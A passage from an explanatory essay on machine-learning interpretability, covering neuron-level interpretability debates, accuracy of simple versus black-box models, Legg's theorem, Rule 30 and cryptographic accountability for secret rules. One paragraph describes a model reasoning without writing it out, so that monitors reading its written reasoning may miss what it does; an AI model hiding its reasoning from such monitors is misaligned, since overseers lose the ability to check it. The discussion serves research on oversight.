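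A method can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the task because it ran a very large number of statistical comparisons without correcting for false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to similar results in AI, where several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. For the neuron described as "ships", one alternative would be "the *Titanic*", and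 another would be that a random network gives equally good scores.

Lee and colleagues say an interpretation should meet three criteria before anyone relies on it. It should be *falsifiable*, meaning that a specific experiment could prove it wrong. It should be *reproducible*, meaning that the same mechanism appears in repeated analyses and on other kinds of input. They cite a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers found using conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. It should also be *predictive*, meaning that people can use it to find inputs that will cause problems before the problems occur. The dilution of the bracket circuit in long texts is a good example.

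More than one explanation can meet these three demands. A and B would each pass all three on their own, unless someone thought to disable both. But an interpretation such as "this neuron detects risky applicants" would fail if nobody could specify an applicant who would count against it.

### Do neurons have one job after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers who had helped to establish that neural networks are tangled, argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis. He counts each neuron's positive and negative directions as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most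 generous measure.

Cammarata blames the earlier results on weak tools and faulty network designs. When he made some standard improvements to Inception v1, without changing its size or training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. Smaller versions also used coarser concepts rather than packing unrelated ones together. For example, they had one neuron for all cars where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that he concluded the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

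Many neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata thinks most of them developed in small, sensible steps. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Whether this neuron detects one thing or two is partly a matter of taste, and he acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations are included. The rise from 1.7% to 90% also compares different models, tools and standards, so it does not measure how much easier networks have become to understand.

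Shone and Dunlap, fellows at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in November using a different method. They examined what each neuron contributes to the model's output and found that it adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. They identified the concepts with the J-lens, a technique for reading out what a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that noise can corrupt its readings, so the 1% figure depends partly on how well the J-lens works.

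Superposition may still exist in the residual stream, the running list of values to which each layer of a transformer adds its results. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap there but not in the neurons, because the residual stream has a much greater need for compression and overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If so, researchers could interpret the neurons one at a time but would still have to separate the overlapping concepts in the residual stream.

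### From readable neurons to an understood network

Someone who knew what every neuron did would still have to understand how the neurons work together. Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons matter at once by setting the weakest activations to zero. Their model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of them for each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups, leaving 320 of 4,096 in each layer, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

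inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
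| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share for Gemma 3 fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but a reader with a perfect description of every neuron in the largest version would still have to follow about 286,000 of them to account for a single token. For the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8% when inneratom-ai includes a group of always-active neurons that the original test had left alone. Choosing the strongest neurons across all groups together would bring this down to 12%.

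These results do not contradict Cammarata's estimate, which is about what each neuron means rather than how many are needed. They help explain how neurons could be mostly readable while networks remain mostly unexplained. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure separately. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to the essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded it as little more than a hunch. Researchers have no agreed way to calculate a percentage like Hilton's. The result would depend on whether understanding means describing the parts, reproducing the behaviour with a circuit or proving something about it, and a network could score well on one of these and close to zero on another.

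Two of the largest research teams in the field have stopped making complete explanation their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

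Part of the reason is urgency. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading only what a model writes may miss more of what it does. It has also proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while translating its activations into words works well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be its main defence.

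## Must more capable algorithms be harder to understand?

A lender that can't understand its network could switch to a simpler model and accept some loss of accuracy. Many researchers have assumed that the loss would be serious. Luke Muehlhauser summarised their view in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, written in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He wrote that people can check the reliability of a system they can inspect in ways that black-box testing does not allow, but that many of AI's most useful methods are among its least transparent. He quotes Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that neural networks usually predict better than decision trees and linear models but are harder to interpret.

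Muehlhauser started from this view but raised several doubts about it. A system of 200 logical rules might be more transparent than a network of 200 linked probabilities, but he asked whether this would still be true with 100,000 of each. He also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the software people use to inspect it.

### Rudin's reply

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as the answers on a loan application. She finds little difference in accuracy between deep networks and much simpler models once such data is properly prepared. For example, three if-then rules that use only age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

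She also criticises a graph from DARPA, the American military research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. Its axes have no scale, and it is not based on data. To produce such a graph from real results, a researcher might have to compare a decision tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, a comparison she considers unfair.

Interpretability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

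*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) responds to Breiman, a statistician who argued in 2001 that simple models are usually less accurate. Rudin thinks he had only two kinds of simple model in mind, linear models and the decision trees produced by his 1984 method. That method chose a tree's questions one at a time and never searched for the best tree overall. Computers can now often find that tree in seconds or minutes.

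Rudin also counts generalised additive models (GAMs) as simple. A GAM gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. The lender's scoring rule subtracts 3 points for every missed payment, but a GAM could subtract 3 for the first, 5 more for the second and almost nothing more for the tenth. An applicant could still read the points for each input from a chart.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company now called FICO, told Leo Breiman in 2001 that he had found no conflict between accuracy and interpretability. His additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Cynthia Rudin thinks it is the norm.

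### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Breiman himself noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film that presents four conflicting accounts of a murder. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate it with data from FICO on which borrowers defaulted. These are some of their results:

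| Model | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (many small trees added together) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |
| Single tree with seven final decisions | About 72% |

The additive risk model, which is interpretable, has the highest score in the table. The differences between models are small relative to the variation between tests, which was about two percentage points for most of these scores. FICO released the data for a competition to explain black boxes, because the organisers thought no interpretable model would be accurate enough.

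The models reached similar accuracy in different ways. When the researchers scrambled the data on how much of their credit limits borrowers were using, the logistic regression's loss rose by 23%, but the boosted trees' loss rose by only 3%. A lender that chose between the models on accuracy alone would also be unknowingly choosing which reasons to give its applicants.

Rudin and colleagues explain why so many models tie, starting from noise, meaning chance in the outcomes:

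1. *Chance makes results vary.* Two borrowers with identical records may fare differently because one falls ill. A model's score on one set of loans is then an uncertain guide to its score on the next.
2. *Complex models overfit.* They can fit accidents in the past loans, which makes them worse at predicting new ones.
3. *Analysts simplify.* They notice the problem when they test models on loans they kept out of training, so they restrict themselves to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
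4. *More models tie.* In the smaller class, a larger share of the models are about equally good.

Chance also limits how much more accurate a complicated model can be than a simple one. If 70 of every 100 borrowers with a particular record repay, no model that uses only the record can predict more than 70 of those 100 outcomes correctly on average.

The next part of the argument is geometrical and comes from *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019). All possible models can be pictured as points on a map, with models that make similar predictions close together. Suppose every point on the map is within a kilometre of a simple model. If the good models fill an area that contains a circle with a radius of one kilometre, at least one simple model must be inside that circle and therefore good. If the area has room for four separate circles of that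 size, it must contain at least four good simple models.

This proof assumes that the good models fill a large enough area and that there are simple models close to all of them. Semenova and colleagues accept that proving whether an interpretable model exists among the good ones is generally difficult. A model counts as "simple" here if it belongs to a simpler class, so a borrower might still find it unreadable. The lender also has to decide what "about equally good" means, since a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy is 5,000 more wrong decisions in every million.

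### Comparisons on tables of data

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. It tested nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the task was to predict a number, and seven on 79 classification datasets, where the task was to choose between two categories. The paper counts these as sixteen methods, although four appear in both groups.

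In regression, the most accurate method was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a type of GAM that can also include interactions between inputs. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, was not significantly worse. Ordinary linear models were among the least accurate, so a lender that insisted on one for its simplicity could get worse predictions than other interpretable models would give. In classification, EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them.

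Billa and colleagues used size as a proxy for interpretability, and compared sizes only within a family of models. Lasso, a linear method, predicted as well as ordinary linear regression with fewer weights. Adding powers and products of the inputs improved lasso's accuracy but made the formula much longer. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with only slightly lower accuracy, but took about 100 times as long to train.

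The benchmark included no black-box methods, so it cannot show how much accuracy a lender would lose by giving up its neural network. Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although that comparison focused on generalized additive models (GAMs).

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested EBM alongside neural networks, boosted trees and other methods on 51 datasets they selected from 1,053. When they tuned each method and combined several versions of it, neural networks and boosted trees took the first four places. A combination of all the methods did better than any one of them. On small datasets, a large neural network pretrained for tabular data did best.

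The ranking is weak evidence against Rudin because it uses Elo ratings, which depend on how often one method beats another, not by how much. A method that won on every dataset by a tenth of a percentage point would get an excellent rating. The ranking suggests that carefully tuned black boxes usually win on tabular data, but it doesn't show that they win by enough to matter to a lender.

The gap also depends on the data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), GAMs remain competitive on tables, especially small ones, but do worse when the outcome depends mostly on complicated interactions between inputs. For example, a GAM without interactions cannot follow the simple rule "approve people who have exactly one of these two features". It would have to give negative totals to people with neither feature and to people with both. Those two totals have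 the same sum as the totals for the two groups with one feature each, so at least one of these groups must also have a negative total and be wrongly refused. A decision tree can follow the rule with three questions.

Some researchers try to make neural networks themselves interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025) presents such a network for tabular data, which beat other interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested. It matched black-box models on some datasets but was slightly less accurate than the best tree-based methods on another.

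### Language models built to be interpretable

Rudin's claim that simple models can match complex ones does not extend to every problem. She distinguishes noisy problems, such as predicting default, from problems where the input determines the answer, such as whether a picture contains a chair. She puts images and language in the second group and accepts that extremely complicated networks dominate both, though she argued in 2018 that researchers could build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

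Language does not fit this division neatly. Predicting the next word involves a lot of chance, since many words could follow "she ordered a". Yet no small tree or formula predicts text nearly as well as a large language model, so noise alone can't be enough to make simple models competitive. The other assumption, that every good complex model has a simple one close to it, probably fails for language.

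Researchers have therefore tried to make part of a large network readable. In a concept bottleneck, the network scores the input on a list of named concepts, then calculates its output from those scores alone. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this often reduces accuracy, because the list may leave out information the task requires. Hybrid designs add a second channel for the missing information. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that interpretable designs, including weight-sparse transformers, typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

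Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the sacrifice required to make a model interpretable need not grow with the model's size. They work at Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, the model with about 33,000 labelled concepts that Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues tested. They used software to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts. They put a concept module between the main network and the final step that chooses words, so that anyone can split each possible word's score exactly into contributions from concepts and a remainder.

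To measure how much the module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, across a roughly thousandfold range of computation. For models that predict the next token, each tenfold increase in computation reduced the loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. They think the improvement with the module looks too fast because the smallest models were too small for such a long list of concepts, which made their losses unusually high. They don't claim that interpretable models would eventually overtake ordinary ones, although these rates would imply it if they continued.

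On standard tests, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is a good result for the amount of training, but the comparison does not show how much of any shortfall came from the concepts and how much from training less.

The team's four measures of interpretability also improved as its models grew. In Steerling-8B, about 88% of the prediction passes through the concept module, but the labelled concepts account for less than that because the module also contains unlabelled ones. A judge rated the match between concepts and related words 3.77 out of 5 on average. None of the four measures tests whether a person can predict what the model will do.

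The concept module makes up only about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. An ordinary transformer performs most of the computation, including determining which concepts apply. If such a model refused a loan, the lender could learn that the concept "financial trouble" counted heavily against the applicant, but not how a computation involving billions of weights had detected financial trouble in her application.

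### Legg's theorem

These experiments can't rule out a better design that is both simple and powerful. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves a limit that applies to every possible design. It considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next bit. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The *complexity*, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

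Take a very simple predictor that guesses 0 first and afterwards always guesses that the last bit will repeat. We can defeat it by always writing the opposite of its guess:

| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1010…, a simple alternating pattern, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. The same method works against any predictor that a computer can run. If the predictor guesses randomly, we write whichever bit it is less likely to guess, and it does no better than chance.

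The sequence that defeats a predictor is barely more complex than the predictor. To generate it, we need only the predictor's own program and a short instruction to run it and write the opposite. If *c* is the length of that instruction, then:

complexity of the sequence ≤ complexity of the predictor + c

Suppose *c* is 100 bits and we want a predictor that can learn every sequence with complexity up to 10,000 bits. There is a sequence it cannot learn, and that sequence must have a complexity of more than 10,000 bits. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be more than 9,900 bits. In general, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must have about that much complexity itself.

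Legg also proved that the predictor needs hardly any more bits. It could try every program of up to 1,000 bits and use one whose output matches the sequence so far. However, some programs get stuck and stop producing output, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Legg therefore builds the number of programs that never get stuck into the predictor, which stops waiting once that many programs have produced the next output. Storing this number takes about 1,021 bits, and the other instructions have a fixed length.

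Legg then showed that we can't use mathematics to identify very powerful predictors. If we could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a very high complexity, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which is a contradiction because a predictor this powerful has no short description. He estimates that such proofs become impossible at a complexity of around 1,000 bits.

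### What the theorem leaves open

The sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely hard to compute. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the *n*th bit, which surely includes any sequence people could produce in practice. But this predictor is too slow to use, since after reading 100 bits it could need more than 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one. Legg points out that his main result also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, so any predictor that is both short and fast will fail on some sequence that a fairly short and fast program can generate.

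Complexity in Legg's sense is also different from being hard to understand. No short program could generate Wikipedia, but a reader can find the article on Norway and understand it without reading the rest. A short program can still be hard to follow, as students found with the one for "ancestor". Legg's theorem means that a very powerful predictor must contain a lot of information, but it does not determine how that information is organised. Legg expects highly complex theories of prediction to be very difficult, if not practically impossible, to analyse mathematically, but an auditor may not need to analyse the whole system if she can find and check the part that matters.

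### Do readable learners stay readable?

Some researchers hope to write a short, elegant program for general intelligence that people could understand and therefore make safe. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Wyeth thinks a fairly short program for general intelligence is possible but would become unreadable as it learned and changed itself. He describes the essay as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support.

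His first example is language models. The algorithms that train and run them are fairly simple, but the trained models are extremely complicated. He connects this to Legg's theorem by pointing out that people care about what a model can learn from a prompt after training, when the learner is the complicated trained model.

Wyeth also draws on the theory of compression. A file that repeats "income 40,000" a thousand times can be made much shorter by writing the phrase once with a count. A file that cannot be shortened any further has no patterns left and looks like random noise. If learning is a form of compression, a system that has learned a great deal may look like noise to anyone who does not know how to read it. His last argument uses Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program because, for every program that solves them, a much faster one exists. Wyeth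 suspects that programs tend to become more complicated as they approach the limits of what is possible.

The argument from compression is strongest for a system that has to be as small as possible. A programmer who adds comments and clear names makes a program longer but easier to read, and it works just as well. A powerful system with storage to spare could also be larger than necessary and easier to understand. Guide Labs' models matched their labelled concepts better as they grew, which is some evidence against a general trend towards opacity.

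Wyeth concludes that a simple starting program is not necessarily safer, since a complicated one that pursues the same goal may be about as safe. One reader replied that a well-understood design could at least block particular kinds of failure. Another argued that the complexity comes from the world. A program can know that tyres are usually black only if someone writes this into its code or the program learns it. Writing in millions of such facts makes the code enormous. If the program learns them instead, its code may be readable while what it has learned is not.

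Some people still hope for systems that are both readable and powerful. They accept that such a system would be enormous, but think it could be organised like an encyclopedia, because they think the world divides into parts that people can understand separately. However, ordinary training rewards a language model only for predicting text, not for arranging its knowledge for readers the way Wikipedia's editors arrange articles. Guide Labs added a reward for matching labelled concepts, but that reward directly shapes only the last stage of the calculation.

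## Can an algorithm have one of these properties without the others?

A learned model organised like an encyclopedia might be open to inspection and readable article by article, yet still surprise its readers. Whether this is possible depends on how the four properties are related, and people who call them "different" may be making any of three claims.

The claim that interpretability, transparency and predictability are distinct may mean only that the words differ in meaning, which doesn't settle whether an algorithm can have one property without another. Having three equal sides and having three equal angles are different ideas, but no triangle has one without the other. The claim may instead mean that an algorithm can have one property without another, which a single example is enough to prove. Or it may mean that the properties often occur separately in the systems people use. Properties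 that can occur separately may still usually occur together, as height and big feet do in people. To find out whether this is true of interpretability and predictability, researchers have to measure many real systems.

### Five separating cases

| Case | Can people inspect it? | Do they understand it? | Can they predict it? | Can they reconstruct a run later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30, a one-line program | Yes | Yes | Not far ahead, without running it | Yes |
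| A fair lottery | Yes | Yes | Not the winner | Only if someone records the draw |
| A sealed device that always shows a green light | No | No | Yes | Only its output |
| A large network with complete logs | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| The lender's scoring rule, with no files kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Anyone can understand a lottery that draws one of a million numbered balls, and can work out that each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. But nobody can predict which ticket will win, and the lottery would be unfair if somebody could. Tax authorities also sometimes choose whom to audit at random, so that people who cheat can't tell whether they will be caught.

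Someone who knows nothing about how the sealed device works can still predict it, but her forecasts rely entirely on its past behaviour. If the device contains a counter that turns the light red on the thousandth day, she will be right 999 times and then wrong, because nothing she could observe before that day would reveal the counter.

An engineer with a network's complete logs can troubleshoot its code, but *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* points out that the engineer can't interpret the billions of calculations behind a mistake. The logs record what happened in the original run, even if a second run gives a different answer, as with the batched servers.

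The lender that kept no files could have recorded its decisions, so its scoring rule is recordable even though its past runs are lost. A secret ballot is a stricter example, because the counting is simple and public but officials deliberately make it impossible to reconstruct who voted for whom.

### Rule 30

Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, which means that it turns a row of black and white cells into a new row, over and over. Each new cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one to the left (*p*), the one directly above (*q*) and the one to the right (*r*). The new cell is black if exactly one of these statements is true:

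- *p* is black.
- At least one of *q* and *r* is black.

Starting from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule gives:

| Row | Cells | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 111 | 1 |
| 3 | 11001 | 0 |
| 4 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 5 | 110010001 | 1 |

The Rule 30 pattern is simple enough for a child to continue with a pencil, but its middle column looks random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that the column doesn't start repeating in the first billion steps, which contain 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. The obvious way to find the middle cell of a distant row is to work out every row before it, which takes on the order of a trillion cell updates for row 1,000,000.

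Rule 30 makes a cell black when *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* is odd. Dropping the last term gives Rule 150, which has a shortcut. Under Rule 150, we can find the color of any cell in the column next to the middle without calculating the rows above it. We write the row number in binary and count the zeros at the end, and the cell is black if the count is odd. The number 6 is 110 in binary, so the cell in row 6 is black. One million ends in six zeros in binary, so the cell in row 1,000,000 is white.

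Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if nothing can significantly reduce the work needed to determine its behaviour. He strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible, but nobody has proved it. In 2019 he offered prizes for answers to three questions about the middle column, including whether a shortcut exists. All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem. Rule 30 is in the table because nobody knows a shortcut, but someone may still find one.

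An observer with a faster computer can predict even an irreducible system by running a copy of it and getting the result first. Some facts about Rule 30 are also easy to predict. About half the cells in the middle column of the next million rows will probably be black, and Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler notes that every diagonal parallel to the right edge eventually repeats.

### Are learned models irreducible?

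Wolfram thinks irreducibility also explains why neural networks are hard to understand. In *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he replaces the network with a grid in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. Training changes the rule in one randomly chosen cell at a time and keeps any change that doesn't make the result worse.

One of Wolfram's training goals was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. Training usually produced a complicated pattern that happened to last that long. Wolfram could build a much simpler solution by hand, by putting one cell's rule in the right place, but training didn't normally find it. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were there. He concludes that we can trace every step of a trained model but shouldn't expect a general explanation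 of why it works. He also concludes that a system we can fully understand or guarantee in advance must have less computing power.

These experiments show that training can produce a messy solution even when a tidy one exists. They are weaker evidence of irreducibility, because a computation can look complicated and still have a shortcut. Wolfram says only that we can expect the processes to be irreducible. He also accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of regularity, and gives smooth training curves as an example. The circuit that matches quotation marks in a sparse network is another example and, unlike a training curve, it explains a particular behaviour.

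Irreducibility also matters less for a single loan decision than for row one billion of Rule 30. A lender with a copy of the network can quickly find out what it will do with an application by running it. An AI agent that takes thousands of steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones, is more like Rule 30.

People often need only an approximate answer. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped the cells of automata into larger blocks and found that irreducible systems can be predictable at this coarser level. *Prediction* (2010) describes the same effect in an office, where nobody can follow the paths of some 10²⁵ air molecules for more than a few collisions, but the temperature is easy to forecast. Coarse forecasts help a lender more than a loan applicant, because the applicant wants to know about one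 decision.

### When the definition decides the answer

Some of the five cases hold only under certain definitions. If we follow Kim and colleagues or Mittelstadt and call a model interpretable when a person can predict its results, the sealed device becomes highly interpretable, because everyone knows the light will be green. The lottery becomes uninterpretable, and so does Rule 30 at distant rows, although a child can learn its rule in a minute.

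If we defined interpretability as people's ability to predict a model's output, we would need another word for knowing how the model works, which is what the mortgage auditor wanted. We also couldn't test whether understanding a model helps people predict it, because interpretable models would be more predictable by definition. The apartment-price experiments were informative because they measured people's ability to predict the model separately from their ability to correct its mistakes.

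Barbiero and colleagues consider prediction necessary but not sufficient for interpretability, so they avoid calling the sealed device interpretable. They still count the lottery and distant rows of Rule 30 as uninterpretable.

Other definitions rule out different combinations. Tomova, Gilthorpe and colleagues, in *Defining the transparency, explainability, and interpretability of algorithms*, arrange three properties in a ladder:

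- An algorithm is *transparent* if there is enough information about how people developed it, what variables it includes and why, and where they trained, tested and used it.
- It is *explainable* if it is transparent and people can also explain technically how it computes an output.
- It is *interpretable* if it is explainable and people also know the context, what the variables mean and how they relate to one another.

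On this ladder, an algorithm can't be interpretable without being transparent. The lender's rule would be explainable but not interpretable if income were renamed "factor 7". Tomova and colleagues want to stop health researchers from reading causes into a model just because they can follow its arithmetic, and the ladder is useful for that. But its standard for interpretability is so high that even the ordinary scoring rule may not meet it, unless someone knows how income and missed payments are related to each other and to default.

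### Checking a secret rule

Most proposals for holding algorithms to account start with disclosure. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that disclosing a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that an organisation followed it. They call their goal *procedural regularity*, which has four parts:

- The organisation used the same rule for every decision.
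- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the decisions would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random inputs.

Disclosure isn't sufficient, because the lender could publish its formula and still let a manager refuse an applicant on a whim. The applicant would know the formula but not whether the lender had used it to decide her case.

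To see why disclosure isn't necessary, suppose the lender wants to keep its weights secret. It could follow these steps:

1. *Commit to the rule.* Before it takes any applications, the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. One way to make a commitment is to hash the rule together with a long random number, which serves as the key. (Without the random number, a competitor could hash guesses such as "2, −3, 5" until one matched.)
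2. *Commit to the case.* The lender makes similar commitments to the applicant's data and to its decision.
3. *Prove that they match.* It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision. The proof reveals none of the three.
4. *Open the envelope if challenged.* A court can order the lender to hand over the rule and the key, and check them against the original commitment.

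A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to her again. She would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row whether he swapped them, so if she gets all 20 right, he can be confident that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which one is red.

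Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the American Diversity Visa Lottery, which grants 50,000 visas a year. The software puts the applicants from each country in random order and selects people from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect the government of choosing its friends, and this suspicion can expose winners to reprisals at home. Because of programming errors and poor management, the first results reported for the 2012 fiscal year lottery were incorrect.

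Publishing the software and the list of applicants would violate their privacy and still not show that the draw was fair. The program appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners. Officials could also run it repeatedly until they liked the outcome, and nobody could tell.

Kroll and colleagues would generate all the random choices from one seed. The seed could combine a number the government committed to in advance with others drawn at a public ceremony. This would make the lottery recordable without making it more predictable, because an auditor could reproduce the draw exactly afterwards but nobody could predict the winners beforehand.

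*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to court orders for surveillance, which have to stay secret from their targets. It proposes that judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they did and prove that their actions were consistent. It reports that the tools run efficiently.

### What these proofs leave out

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a proof that the lender followed its rule doesn't show that the rule was good. Their tools can also prove certain facts about a rule, such as that a credit score would stay the same if the applicant's gender were different. The imaginary mortgage bank could easily have proved this for race, because its network never received anyone's race. The proof would have been valid but would have missed the discrimination, which came through addresses.

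*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that accountability requires both information and the ability to question the reasons for a decision. A proof that hides the rule doesn't reveal those reasons. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* also argues that uninterpretable models threaten decision-makers' ability to account for their systems, but says people may overestimate the problem, partly because many systems use simpler models.

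These tools also have practical limits. A commitment fixes the data the lender used but doesn't show that the data were true, so it wouldn't catch errors like those in the mistyped COMPAS questionnaires. A lottery operator could enter invented applicants and give their places to friends, and preventing this takes additional methods. Organisations also have to build these tools into a system from the start, and a model that updates itself after every decision needs a new commitment each time.

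Zero-knowledge proofs take more computation when the model is learned. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized work on using them to prove how a company trained its model. An auditor could choose questions and get guaranteed answers without seeing the model or its data. The researchers still had to reduce the computation required and had yet to extend the system beyond logistic regression.

Outsiders can verify that an organisation applied a rule consistently even if the rule is secret and impossible for them to understand. This helps an applicant who suspects that someone singled her out, but not one who thinks the rule itself is unfair.

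### Do measures of the same property agree?

The five cases show that an algorithm can have one of these properties without the others, but two of the cases, a sealed box with a light and a one-line program, are not ordinary systems. To find out whether the same is true of ordinary systems, researchers first need measures that capture the properties they are meant to measure. Whether a measure does so is a question of construct validity, a term that *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) traces to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955.

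Two thermometers should agree with each other more than either agrees with a barometer. In 1959 Campbell and Fiske turned this idea into a test for psychological measurements, which requires at least two properties, each measured by at least two methods. As *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) summarises their criteria, measures of the same property should clearly agree, and should agree more closely than measures of different properties do, even ones that share a method.

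Here is how this might work for interpretability and predictability. All the numbers are invented. Loan officers study five systems, then take a test on what causes each system's decisions and another on what it will decide next. They also fill in a questionnaire about how well they understand each system and how well they think they can predict it. The table ranks the systems from 5 (best) to 1:

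| Invented system | Interpretability, test | Interpretability, questionnaire | Predictability, test | Predictability, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
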